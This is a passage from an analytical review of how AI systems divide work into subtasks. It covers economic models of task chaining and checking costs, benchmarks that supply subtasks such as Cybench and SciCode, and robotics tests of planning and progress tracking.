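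In Jones and Tonetti's accounts for US private business, if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, there would have been essentially no productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at their actual pace on the tasks they already did. In their simulation of future growth, output is only 4% above a constant-growth path by 2040 and 19% above by 2060. The simulation is little guide to how fast AI will improve, because they calibrated it to past automation. They also warn that the numbers will change, since they used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each sector was automated. A more robust result within the model is that output over the next 75 years looks much the same whether machines eventually do everything or people always keep a few tasks.

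In both of these formulas, as in Acemoglu's sum, the tasks could come in any order.

### Checking only at the end of a chain

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, make order matter by adding the cost of checking. They divide work into subtasks called steps, and the firm must complete every step in a fixed order. A person can do a step manually, or AI can do it and a person can check the result, which they call augmentation. AI can also do a step and pass the result unchecked to another AI step, which they call automation. An unbroken run of AI steps is a chain, and a person checks only the output of its last step.

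If any step in a chain fails, the AI repeats the whole chain. A chain running from step *l* to step *r* therefore takes up, on average,

*t*ᵣ / (*q*ₗ × … × *q*ᵣ)

of human time, where *t*ᵣ is the time needed to request and check one attempt at the last step and each *q* is the AI's success rate on a step. Adding a step to the chain lowers the chance of success but adds no check.

Their running example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The times (in minutes) and success rates below are invented.

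| Step | Human does it | Checking one AI attempt | AI success rate | AI does it, checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | 30 | 15 | 20% | 75 |
| 2. Fetch the data | 60 | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| 3. Build the analysis | 40 | 30 | 60% | 50 |
| 4. Draft the report | 90 | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| 5. Present the findings | 30 | 15 | 20% | 75 |

If each step is assigned separately, steps 2 and 4 should go to AI and the other three to the data scientist, for a total of 140 minutes, 80 of them on steps 2 to 4. But if the AI does steps 2 to 4 in a chain, the data scientist spends only 18 / (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 37 minutes on them, and the total falls to 97 minutes. The analysis then goes to AI even though the data scientist is better at it in isolation, because doing it by hand would take 40 minutes and also require a separate check of the data.

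AI's success rate on such a step can be very low. In a numerical example by Demirer and colleagues, AI succeeds only 30% of the time on the second of three steps, which a person can do cheaply. The first step is expensive for a person and easy for AI. The best arrangement chains all three steps and costs 15.6, compared with 35.4 when each step goes to either a person or AI, whichever does it better. The second step goes to AI because it lies between two steps worth chaining, and without the expensive first step, a person would do that step.

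This result largely depends on two assumptions. The first is that checking the final report takes no longer when nobody has seen the analysis behind it. A report can read well and still rest on the wrong data, so the check might have to be more thorough. In the invented example, the three-step chain is no longer faster than the 80-minute arrangement once the final check takes about 39 minutes instead of 18. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that a longer chain might take longer to check, and note that chaining is still worthwhile if the extra checking takes less time than handling the added step separately.

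The second assumption is that failures are random, so repeating the chain helps. The repeated runs Nguyen and Fithian examined suggest that repetition often won't help.

### Scattered steps and sudden savings

Only neighbouring steps can be chained, so their order affects how much AI can save. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, every possible chain is too unreliable, and the firm does all four steps by hand at a cost of 28. If the two good steps come first, the firm chains them, and the cost falls to about 24. The firm uses AI for half the steps in the second order and none in the first, although the steps are the same in both.

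Their fragmentation index measures this scatter. Suppose that checking one AI attempt takes one unit of time at every step and that no step takes a person less than that. The index is then

Σ (1 − *q*ᵢ) min(*m*ᵢ, 1/*q*ᵢ) + Σ *q*ᵢ − Σ *q*ᵢ₋₁*q*ᵢ,

where *m*ᵢ is the time a person needs for step *i*. The formula gives the expected cost of a simple plan made by someone who knows in advance which steps the AI will get right the first time. Each unbroken run of successes costs one check, and every other step costs whatever is cheapest on its own. Only the final sum depends on the order. With success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, that sum is 1.03, and if the good and bad steps alternate it is 0.54, so scattering the same steps adds about half a check. The index is a rough guide, guaranteed only to lie between a quarter of the lowest achievable cost and one and a quarter times that cost.

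Chaining also explains why better AI may change little for a long time and then a great deal. Demirer and colleagues write the success rate on a step as *α*^*d*, where *α* is the general quality of AI and *d* is the difficulty of the step. In their two-step example, the difficulties are 11 and 1, and having a person do both steps costs 14. Until *α* reaches 0.5, better AI saves nothing. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the firm uses AI for the easy step only, and the cost falls gradually to a little over 10. Above 0.92, the firm saves more by chaining both steps, and the cost drops to 4 as *α* approaches 1, so more than 60% of the total saving comes from the last 8% of the quality scale.

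Cost changes continuously in this model, but at 0.92 the division of work changes suddenly, and so does the rate at which further improvement reduces cost. A forecaster who extrapolated savings from the middle stretch would miss both changes.

The results above hold the boundaries between jobs fixed. Over a longer period, firms can also redraw them, and in the model AI could make jobs either broader or narrower. A worker who only checks the end of a chain of steps needs fewer skills, which makes it cheaper to give one person a wider range of work. But AI can also make it cheaper to hand work from one person to another, which favours narrower jobs.

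### Evidence from where people use AI

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know whether AI could help with each step, whether people actually used AI for it, and where it came in the sequence. They used existing human ratings of O*NET tasks to judge whether AI could help, and Anthropic's Economic Index to determine whether people used it. The index matches millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude to O*NET tasks. O*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks, so they obtained the order in two ways.

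The economists gave the language model GPT-5-mini the tasks of each of 872 O*NET occupations and asked for the most reasonable order. They also used the Process Classification Framework of the American Productivity & Quality Center, in which working groups of practitioners list the steps of business processes such as procurement, in sequence where one applies. This gave them 13,482 steps in 525 groups. These steps had no AI labels, so the economists gave each one the labels of the most similarly worded O*NET task if the match was close enough. Only 15% of the steps had such a match, and the economists counted the rest as not using AI. As a result, 4% of the steps in the documented processes count as done with AI, compared with 13% of the O*NET tasks.

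They first asked whether AI-executed steps occur next to each other. In O*NET, the average run of AI-executed steps is 1.45 steps long, longer than in 1,000 random reshufflings of the same tasks. In the documented processes, the average is 1.16, compared with 1.09 in reshuffled sequences. Both differences are larger than chance would produce, but most AI-executed steps are not next to another one.

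They then compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task is about 11 percentage points more likely to be AI-executed if the task just before it is, and the same holds for the task just after. The difference shrinks to between 4 and 6 points when they compare only tasks within related occupations or within one type of activity, which is still sizeable given that only 13% of tasks are AI-executed. Whether a task two places away is AI-executed makes no detectable difference in these stricter comparisons. The documented processes contained too few suitable steps to repeat this test.

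The third test was whether scattered exposure leads to less use of AI. It used a simpler index, which counts each run of adjacent exposed steps as one step and divides the new total by the original number of steps. A five-step process with two exposed steps scores 0.8 if they are adjacent and 1 if they are apart. Among processes with the same share of exposed steps, the model predicts less use of AI where the index is higher.

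The O*NET data show no clear effect, with estimates of −0.01, −0.09 and −0.04 standard deviations in three versions of the test. In the documented processes, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index goes with a fall of 0.35, 0.26 or 0.34 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI, and all three estimates are statistically significant. Demirer and colleagues think the results differ because somebody recorded the order of steps in the documented processes, while a language model guessed the order for O*NET. That is plausible, but the size of the effect also depends on how close a match they required before copying a label. The estimates are −0.26, −0.63 and −0.11 at cut-offs of 0.65, 0.69 and 0.72, and the effect is negative at every cut-off they tried.

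Some of the clustering in the documented processes could also come from the way labels were copied. Neighbouring steps often have similar wording, so they can match the same O*NET task and receive the same label. The data also cannot show that AI performed neighbouring tasks as a chain. Two such tasks count as a chain if people use Claude for each of them, even if different people do so in separate conversations and check every answer. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

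### How far to trust an order that a model supplied

A language model might put tasks with similar subjects next to each other, regardless of the order in which people do them. AI use also depends on subject, so this ordering alone could produce runs of AI-executed steps. The economists checked for this in several ways.

They wrote ten other prompts with different approaches, such as asking which tasks produce what later tasks need or asking for an order that minimises rework. The orderings agreed fairly well, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.6, which means that about 80% of task pairs came in the same order. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones. The three main results barely changed. But consistency alone is weak evidence that the orderings are correct, because a model can make the same mistake under every prompt.

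As a better check, Demirer and colleagues shuffled 345 sets of steps from the documented processes and asked GPT-5-mini to restore the original order. It recovered the exact sequence in 24% of cases and put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Some of the sets have no true order, such as a list of options for mergers and acquisitions that a firm could consider in any sequence.

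They therefore also used computer records of 215,715 real cases, including police fines, hospital treatment for sepsis and loan applications. The model correctly ordered 79% of all pairs of steps, but only 68% of pairs that were next to each other in the sequence. Many of its mistakes came from terse labels. In one travel-expenses record, it put "Request Payment" first, although that is the second-to-last step, when the finance system requests the payout.

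For the final check, they dropped tasks that workers rarely perform, since these might separate steps that normally follow one another. In 11 of 12 versions of the shortened lists, average runs were still longer than in the typical reshuffling, but the difference was clear in only four. The O*NET data still showed no effect of scatter.

These checks suggest that GPT-5-mini can put tasks in a roughly realistic order. They provide weaker evidence that it places the right tasks next to each other, which matters most for the tests. Random ordering mistakes would tend to hide real clustering, which makes the positive results more credible. But a tendency to group tasks on similar subjects would exaggerate clustering, and a model with that tendency could still score well on the shuffled sequences. The neighbour effect within a single type of activity is the best O*NET evidence for chaining because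 it compares similar work with different neighbouring tasks.

### What the share of exposed steps can miss

For forecasters, the models matter more than the size of these early estimates. Even if raters judge every step correctly, the share of exposed steps does not determine how much of the work will go to AI. The share can overstate AI use, as when steps AI does well alternate with steps it does badly and the firm uses no AI at all, or understate it, as with the data scientist's analysis, which goes to AI although a person does it better. Forecasters therefore need to know the order of the steps and the cost of checking as well as the ratings.

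All of these models take the list of steps as given. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks, and Demirer and colleagues hold both the steps and their order fixed. Nobody in the models has to choose the next subtask. A person checking the work between steps could naturally make that choice, but a chain removes the check.

Suppose the data scientist's chain needs two such decisions: whether the data are good enough to analyse, and whether the analysis answers the question. If the AI gets each one right 60% of the time, the chain's success rate falls from 49% to 17%, and the human time it takes rises from 37 minutes to 103. The firm would then do better if a person checked the data first and the AI chained only the analysis and the report, which would take about 76 minutes of human time.

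## Experiments that hand the model its subtasks or its plan

Researchers can measure how much a list of steps like the economists' helps an AI system by giving it the same task twice, once with the subtasks supplied and once without. If the system does much better with the list, part of its difficulty lay in dividing up the work. Some benchmarks always supply the subtasks and compare the system's score on them with its score on the whole task. This comparison can show whether success on the subtasks leads to success on the whole task, but not how the system would have done without the list. A few experiments supply a complete plan, so they test only execution.

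### Forty security puzzles

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 puzzles from four computer-security competitions, each solved by finding a secret string. The easiest puzzle took the first human team to solve it 2 minutes, and the hardest took almost 25 hours. For every puzzle, the researchers also wrote a series of questions that lead towards the answer.

In unguided runs, a model received only the puzzle, while in guided runs it received the questions one at a time. The last question asked for the secret string, so answering it correctly is equivalent to solving the whole puzzle. The researchers also recorded what share of all the questions the model answered correctly. Each model had one attempt in each mode.

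| Model | Puzzles solved, unguided | Puzzles solved, guided | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |
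| Average | 9.7% | 10.9% | 26.5% |

These models are long obsolete, but the comparison is still useful. One puzzle counts for 2.5 percentage points, so most of the differences between the two modes are one or two puzzles. With guidance, the eight models' combined total rose from 31 to 35 solved puzzles out of a possible 320. Four models gained, three lost one puzzle each, and o1-preview solved four in each mode. That model also answered the largest share of questions, so a forecaster who looked only at subtask scores would have ranked it first.

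The two modes also had different step limits, where a step is one command and its output. A model could take 15 steps in an unguided run and 5 steps per question in a guided run. The puzzles have a little over four questions on average, so a guided run allowed about 21 steps on average. But a model that answered an easy question in one step couldn't save the other four for the last question.

Guidance looks more useful when models have several attempts. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts per puzzle, counted the best one, and tried four versions of the software that connects the model to the computer. On average the models solved 15.9% of the puzzles unguided and 20.0% guided, and guidance did not lower the score in any version. In the most favourable case for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of puzzles solved rose from 20% to 27.5% with guidance, and the model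 solved a puzzle that had taken the first human team about two hours. In unguided runs, no model solved a puzzle that had taken people more than 11 minutes.

Some of this help came from the wording of the questions. In one puzzle, the second question asks which file contains a certain flaw, and the third gives the file's name. GPT-4o got the second question wrong but still found the secret string. A list of subtasks can therefore give away part of the solution as well as the order of work. On the hardest puzzle, the questions pointed towards the right method, but no model could carry it out.

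By 2026 at least one developer was scoring models only on the questions. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper from the security company Alias Robotics about its own models, reports results on all 171 questions, with one attempt and five steps for each. The company's largest model answered 56.1% correctly, and Opus-5.5, a large general-purpose model, answered 29.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 43.9% two years earlier, also with five steps per question.

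General-purpose models are unlikely to have become worse at these questions in the meantime. The two tests used different software around the model and averaged scores differently. Zhang and colleagues calculated a percentage for each puzzle first, while Mayoral-Vilches pooled the questions. An audit attributed another model's low score of 5.3% partly to the software that read its answers. Mayoral-Vilches prefers the fixed budget because its results are easier to reproduce than the figures developers publish, which can count the best of several attempts. The fixed budget is reasonable for comparing models on the same set-up, but a five-step score on single questions and a best-of-several score can differ widely for the same model, and neither measures the chance that it solves a whole puzzle at the first try.

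### Research code in pieces

For *SciCode*, Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked scientists to turn code from their own research into test problems and divide each problem into subproblems. The benchmark has 80 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, with 338 subproblems in total. The model writes code for each subproblem in turn, and a problem counts as solved only if the code for every subproblem passes its tests. In the standard version, the model has to build on its own earlier code, including any mistakes.

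The best model of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26% of the subproblems but only 4.6% of the whole problems (3 of 65). When the scientists added an explanation of the relevant theory to each subproblem, the scores rose to 35.4% and 12.3%.

Because of gaps like this one, many researchers think that skill at the parts of a task doesn't reliably add up to skill at the whole. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) draw that conclusion from 27 papers about AI agents in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. In one travel-planning benchmark they cite, GPT-4 satisfied single constraints fairly often but produced an acceptable complete plan only 0.6% of the time. However, many of the results they cite are from old models. They also list faulty measurement as a recurring problem, and SciCode turned out to have a lot of it.

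In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark's 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which could cause it to reject a correct solution. They dropped one problem that had no definite answer, corrected the rest, and ran twelve recent models on both versions with the explanations included. Scores rose by 29 to 40 percentage points on subproblems and by 53 to 70 points on whole problems.

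| Model | Subproblems, original | Subproblems, corrected | Whole problems, original | Whole problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 15.6% | 70.3% |

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on parts and on whole problems shrank from 35 points to 6. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth on whole problems after the corrections.

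Wrong answer keys can make even a perfect solver appear to have trouble combining steps, because under the all-or-nothing rule one wrong key fails the whole problem, just as one wrong answer does. Suppose every problem has five steps and a random 10% of the steps have wrong keys. A perfect solver would pass 90% of the steps but only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the problems.

In SciCode, defects that could cause correct work to be rejected affected 54% of the subproblems and 91% of the whole problems. If every such defect caused a failure, a perfect solver would have passed 46% of the subproblems and 9% of the whole problems. The weakest of the twelve models scored 45% and 9% on the original version. Most models did better, because many defects cause only some correct solutions to be rejected. In the largest group, 77 defects, the question doesn't specify a convention that the answer key requires, such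 as which of two valid signs to use, so a model can still pass if it happens to choose the expected one.

Hu and colleagues say that stating these conventions doesn't reduce the scientific difficulty of the problems. That seems right for a choice of sign, because a working scientist could pick either one and continue. But the same team found the defects, corrected them and reviewed the corrections, and no outside group has checked the corrections blind.

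Even on the corrected version, the subproblem score doesn't determine the score on whole problems. GPT-5.5 failed 14 subproblems, all within six problems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed only five subproblems, but each was in a different problem, so it failed five whole problems, almost as many as GPT-5.5.

The explanations matter more. They are optional, and without them three of the strongest models still solved 80% to 83% of the corrected subproblems. Their scores on whole problems fell much further, to between 52% and 66%. When Hu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that some of the explanations had led the models through a derivation step by step. Such an explanation divides a subproblem further, into steps that the official list leaves out. In a problem about trapped nanoparticles, three models without the explanation derived three mutually inconsistent sets of equations. In another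 problem, all three models used the textbook equations instead of the unusual ones specified in the question. The explanation helped by repeating the instruction at the point where it applied.

### A plan with nothing left to decide

The security puzzles and SciCode leave the model to work out how to do each subtask. Sinha and colleagues wanted to test execution alone, so they gave the model the plan and all the knowledge the task requires. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. They supplied the plan by naming a word at every turn, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

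They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of the model's own record of mistakes. The researchers showed this by replacing the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varying how many were wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the new number properly, even to a wrong total. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did. Much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record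 was correct, but wrong entries lowered their accuracy too.

This effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting the record of earlier answers also helped models that didn't reason.

Reasoning made an even larger difference when the researchers gave many words at once and looked for the longest list a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of 2025, couldn't get past six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If each word counts as one step, GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps. (A model can add up parts of a list separately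 and then combine them, so the steps don't all depend on one another as they would in most long projects.)

These results make every comparison between guided and unguided runs harder to interpret. A system that fails a long task may have had a good plan but made mistakes while carrying it out. The final score doesn't distinguish this failure from bad planning, and a list of subtasks won't fix it. But the results also show that this weakness can shrink quickly, since the models that failed within 15 turns and the model that added over 2,000 numbers are from the same year.

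### A million moves and a known strategy

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier experiments, reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution almost always failed beyond five or six disks. But Meyerson and colleagues' voting system solved the 20-disk version with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not produce long reasoning.

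Each call gave the model the current position of the disks, the previous move, and a strategy for solving the puzzle. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed on to the next call. The system discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, because such replies were more often wrong.

Voting worked well here because the model's errors were almost entirely random. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model got no position wrong in both. But one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of votes before one answer led by the required margin.

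Dividing the task into single moves gave Meyerson and colleagues a practical benefit, whereas a forecaster who divides a list of subtasks more finely only changes the verdict. They calculated what it would cost to give each call more than one move. Two votes agree only if every move in the sequence matches, so the cost eventually rises steeply as sequences get longer. With one error in a thousand moves, their formulas imply that 1,000 moves per call would cost nearly twice as much as one move per call, and 10,000 moves per call more than 10,000 times as much.

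All this depends on knowing the decomposition in advance. The player can follow a fixed rule to choose which disk to move next from any position. A short list of disks describes the position completely, nothing outside the puzzle can change it, and the number of moves is known from the start. A reporter who learns on the phone that the council changed its terms has none of these advantages.

However, when Meyerson and colleagues left the strategy out of the prompt, models suggested it more often than any other. A model can therefore sometimes supply the plan as well as follow it, though Towers of Hanoi is a famous puzzle with a published solution. The researchers have also begun to test a system in which some model calls generate ways to split a problem in two and others vote on them. They report promising results on multiplying long numbers, a problem that also has a well-known decomposition.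 They leave open whether some important problems cannot be split this way.

### Procedures written by people and by models

Many ordinary jobs fall between a fixed puzzle and a research project. They vary from case to case, but an experienced person can write down a procedure that usually works. Hsiao and colleagues tested how much such a procedure helps an AI agent. Each procedure divides a task into subtasks, some of which it divides further, and states what must be true before the agent may move on.

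One of their tests was a simplified form of the travel-planning benchmark that GPT-4 had failed. The agent had to choose an outward flight, a return flight and a hotel for each of 43 requests. Without a procedure, the open model gpt-oss-120b never chose the correct outward flight. With a procedure written by a person, it chose the outward flight correctly in 81% of cases, both flights in 60%, and both flights and the hotel in 40%.

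The benefit varied a good deal. In one test, the agent had to find a dish it could make from each of 20 lists of ingredients. A procedure raised the same model's success rate from 0% to 25%, and raised that of a 70-billion-parameter model with extra training in programming from 50% to 80%. In a block-stacking puzzle, gpt-oss-120b still succeeded 70% of the time on the larger problems with a procedure, and less than 5% of the time without one. A model with a sixth as many parameters did better with a procedure than gpt-oss-120b did without one.

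Part of the difference has a rather trivial cause. Without a procedure, gpt-oss-120b often kept rereading the request and the rules, without taking notes, until it ran out of time. In the block-stacking puzzle, the researchers could reduce this problem by requiring notes on both files as part of the agent's goal. In the recipe test, the model tended to name a dish at once without looking anything up. A procedure prevents both failures, but a one-sentence instruction or a newer model might too, and neither would require anyone to work out the whole job beforehand.

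Besides listing the subtasks, the procedures included a person's criteria for when a subtask was finished, and deciding that is part of choosing the next one. Before the agent could go on to the return flight, its notes had to include a flight number and a cost for the first flight, for the right route and date. A separate call to the model checked this. The experiment can't separate the benefits of these checks, the order of work, and having the model work on one thing at a time.

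Hsiao and colleagues also had a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write procedures after giving it the problem description, the agent's instructions and two examples of the format. In the block-stacking and unit-moving puzzles, the agent succeeded more often with these procedures than with none, but results were mixed when compared with the human-written procedures. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a model can do some of the dividing itself, and it comes from models more than a year old.

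### What the writer of the list already knew

The people who wrote these subtasks had usually solved the task first. Zhang and colleagues have a working solution to every security puzzle, and the SciCode scientists began with code that already did the job. Their lists therefore leave out the dead ends and the decision about whether the problem was worth pursuing. A high score with such a list shows that a model could do the remaining work for someone who already knows the steps, but nobody knows the steps for a problem that hasn't been solved.

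A procedure for a whole class of tasks is different because it only has to be written once. After someone writes down how to book a trip, an agent can follow the procedure for thousands of requests. If the agent needs no further help, those requests are automated, even though a person planned the work. A guided test may therefore suit forecasts about routine jobs like this, but it will be misleading for jobs in which each case needs its own list of subtasks, as every SciCode problem does.

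The design is also better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. If a model fails even with a good list of subtasks, as with the hardest security puzzle, the lack of a list can't have been its only difficulty. If it succeeds only with the list, the reason could be the order of the subtasks, a hint in their wording, a larger budget or a check on whether each subtask is complete. Equal budgets and questions that don't reveal earlier answers would rule out some of these explanations.

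As models improve, the guided scores will become less useful to forecasters because many systems will score near the maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol already scores 98% on the corrected subproblems when given the explanations, so there is almost no room left to measure improvement in how it carries out that list. The score doesn't measure whether it could have drawn up the list itself. Each SciCode problem comes with a statement of the overall goal and the required inputs and outputs, which Tian and colleagues consider enough for a scientist to solve it. Researchers could give current models only that statement and compare the results with their scores on the divided version to measure how much of the work the scientists did by splitting the problems.

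## Evidence on choosing the next subtask

An AI system that isn't given a list of subtasks has to write one and update it as it works. This takes several abilities, which researchers can test separately. The system has to make a plan at the start, then know what it has done, judge whether the current subtask is finished, pick a valid next one, and revise the plan if it fails.

### Testing the parts of the choice

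The most complete measurements come from robotics. *LADDER* (2026) is a benchmark of 145 tasks in which a robot arm moves objects around a table. Each task has one to ten subtasks, and in each subtask the arm picks up one object and puts it in a particular place. Nearly all the tasks form "ladders", in which a longer task keeps the scene and subtasks of a shorter one and adds more subtasks. For example, "put the carrot on the plate" becomes "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate". The objects stay the same size, so they don't become harder to grasp as the task gets longer. Some instructions also set an order, exclude an object, or send an object back and forth between two places.

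The researchers tested ten vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) on still pictures, to separate errors of judgment from errors of movement. To test planning, they showed each model the starting scene and the instruction for each task and asked it to list every object with its destination. To test the other abilities, they showed it 562 pictures from the middle of attempts and took the right answers from the simulator's records. The table shows five of the ten models, including those with the best scores for planning, state and next subtask.

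| Model | Whole plan correct | Finished subtasks recognised | Unfinished subtasks recognised | Whole state correct | Valid next subtask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.1% | 59.4% | 96.6% | 70.8% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 72.8% | 86.4% | 56.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 71.1% | 86.4% | 53.2% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.3% | 68.6% | 87.9% | 61.0% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 44.4% | 96.9% | 11.7% | 63.2% |

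The scores for the plan and the state are all-or-nothing. A plan fails if it has one wrong destination, and a description of the scene fails if it gets one subtask wrong. If a model judged each of five subtasks correctly 93% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get the whole state right about 70% of the time. The score for the next subtask is more lenient because any unfinished subtask counts as valid, except in 47 tasks with a fixed order, where only the first unfinished one does. GPT-6 Astra can therefore have the best score for picking the next subtask while getting the whole state right only about half the time.

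The instruction never changes in these tasks, so a correct plan stays correct, but the system has to track its progress as the scene changes. Suppose the plan is to put the carrot on the plate and then the spoon. If the model doesn't detect that the carrot is already there, it sends the arm back and may lift the carrot off. If the carrot has rolled off but the model still registers it as on the plate, the model moves on to the spoon and the task fails. The arm can also knock the carrot off while reaching for the spoon, so that an accurate record of progress becomes out of date. A forecaster who tested only the initial plan would miss all of these errors.

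### A forecast from single subtasks

*LADDER* also lets us test a forecast of success on longer tasks based on success on single subtasks. The researchers used low-level controllers, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. These controllers learned from demonstrations of short jobs, such as putting one object in a container, and succeeded 85.4% of the time on tasks with a single subtask. From that rate, the product rule predicts about 73% success on tasks with two subtasks and 45% on tasks with five.

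The table below compares such predictions with the results for four systems, pooling the benchmark's three sets of simulated tasks. Each prediction starts from that system's success rate on one subtask.

| System | One subtask | Two: predicted | Two: actual | Five: predicted | Five: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 85.4% | 73% | 26.9% | 45% | 0.0% |
| Controller with planner and checker | 80.2% | 64% | 58.4% | 33% | 8.3% |
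| Controller with true subtasks and checks | 80.2% | 64% | 64.7% | 33% | 11.1% |
| GPT-Policy | 89.6% | 80% | 86.4% | 58% | 51.9% |

The controller alone received the whole instruction at once and did far worse than the rule predicts. In the second system, a vision-language model listed the subtasks at the start, and the software sent them to the controller one at a time. The model checked a picture after each attempt, and the software repeated the subtask if the model classified it as unfinished. This more than doubled the success rate on instructions with two subtasks, but on those with five, the system still succeeded at only a quarter of the rate the rule predicts.

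This is only a rough check, because the sets of tasks differ. One of the three simulated environments supplied half of the one-subtask attempts and 78% of the five-subtask attempts. The longer tasks also include instructions with no single-subtask version, such as moving an object to one place and then another. The mix of environments alone can't explain the controller's drop to zero, because it failed every five-subtask attempt in all three.

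### When execution is the bottleneck

The third row of the table is the strongest evidence that the failures don't come mainly from choosing the wrong subtask. In that test, the simulator supplied the correct list of subtasks and reported when each was finished, so the system could not get the plan or the state wrong. It still completed only 11.1% of the five-subtask tasks. The researchers conclude that physical execution is the main bottleneck for these controllers.

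One reason for the shortfall is that subtasks share a time limit. When the controller could not pick up an object, it often spent most of the time moving aimlessly around it. In two of the three environments, the software kept retrying the same object until time ran out, so the system never started 22% of its subtasks in one environment and 43% in the other. Deciding when to leave a difficult object and return to it later is also a choice of subtask, which a fixed rule made here. But a better rule might not have helped much, because success requires every object to reach its destination. In the third environment, the software set difficult objects aside on most tasks, and the system still completed only two of 24 five-subtask attempts.

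Better checking also shifted failures from leaving subtasks too early to being unable to complete them. Without a checker, the software left between 33% and 43% of all subtasks too early and never came back to them. The checker reduced this to 3.4%, but overall success rose only from 21.7% to 25.0%. The controller could not have done many of the abandoned subtasks anyway.

For these controllers, noticing a failure helped only when another attempt had a reasonable chance of success. This is hard to reconcile with the general claim in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents, that success on long tasks depends more on noticing and recovering from failure than on how well the model performs each step.

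The best system on the benchmark, GPT-Policy, succeeded in 62.0% of attempts. It uses GPT-6 Astra to choose one tool call at a time, such as moving the arm or closing the gripper, and shows the model a new picture before the next choice. The system has no complete list of subtasks to follow. Its results are also close to what the product rule predicts, even on tasks with ten subtasks, where it succeeded 39% of the time against a prediction of 33%. If choosing the next action became much harder as tasks got longer, its success rate on these tasks should have been well below the prediction.

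Choosing subtasks as it goes is only part of the reason for GPT-Policy's advantage, however. It also uses programmed movement commands instead of the learned controller, and in simulation it receives exact depth measurements. PSP-Agent also has programmed movements and exact depth, but it lists its subtasks first. It completed 40.1% of attempts, but it runs on a different model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and wrongly marked 16.2% of its subtasks as complete. GPT-Policy's model calls cost about $4 per attempt, compared with 13 cents for PSP-Agent.

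In smaller tests on physical robots, the three systems tested ranked in the same order. On one robot arm, the controller alone completed 1.2% of tasks with two or three subtasks. Adding the planner and checker raised that to 31.0%, and PSP-Agent completed 76.2%.

### Revising a plan and keeping track of progress

In *LADDER*, a robot controller that replanned the remaining work after a failure, up to three times, completed about the same share of attempts as one that repeated the failed subtask. This makes sense if the original plan was usually right and the arm failed to carry it out.

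Revision matters more when the plan itself is wrong, because an agent that commits to the wrong approach can try small variations of it until it runs out of steps. *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household chores such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. A model first divides the chore into three to eight subtasks, and a separate model call scores every action from 0 to 10 for progress. The system makes small corrections every few steps, but if five scores in a row fall below 4, it prompts the model to diagnose the problem and write a new plan.

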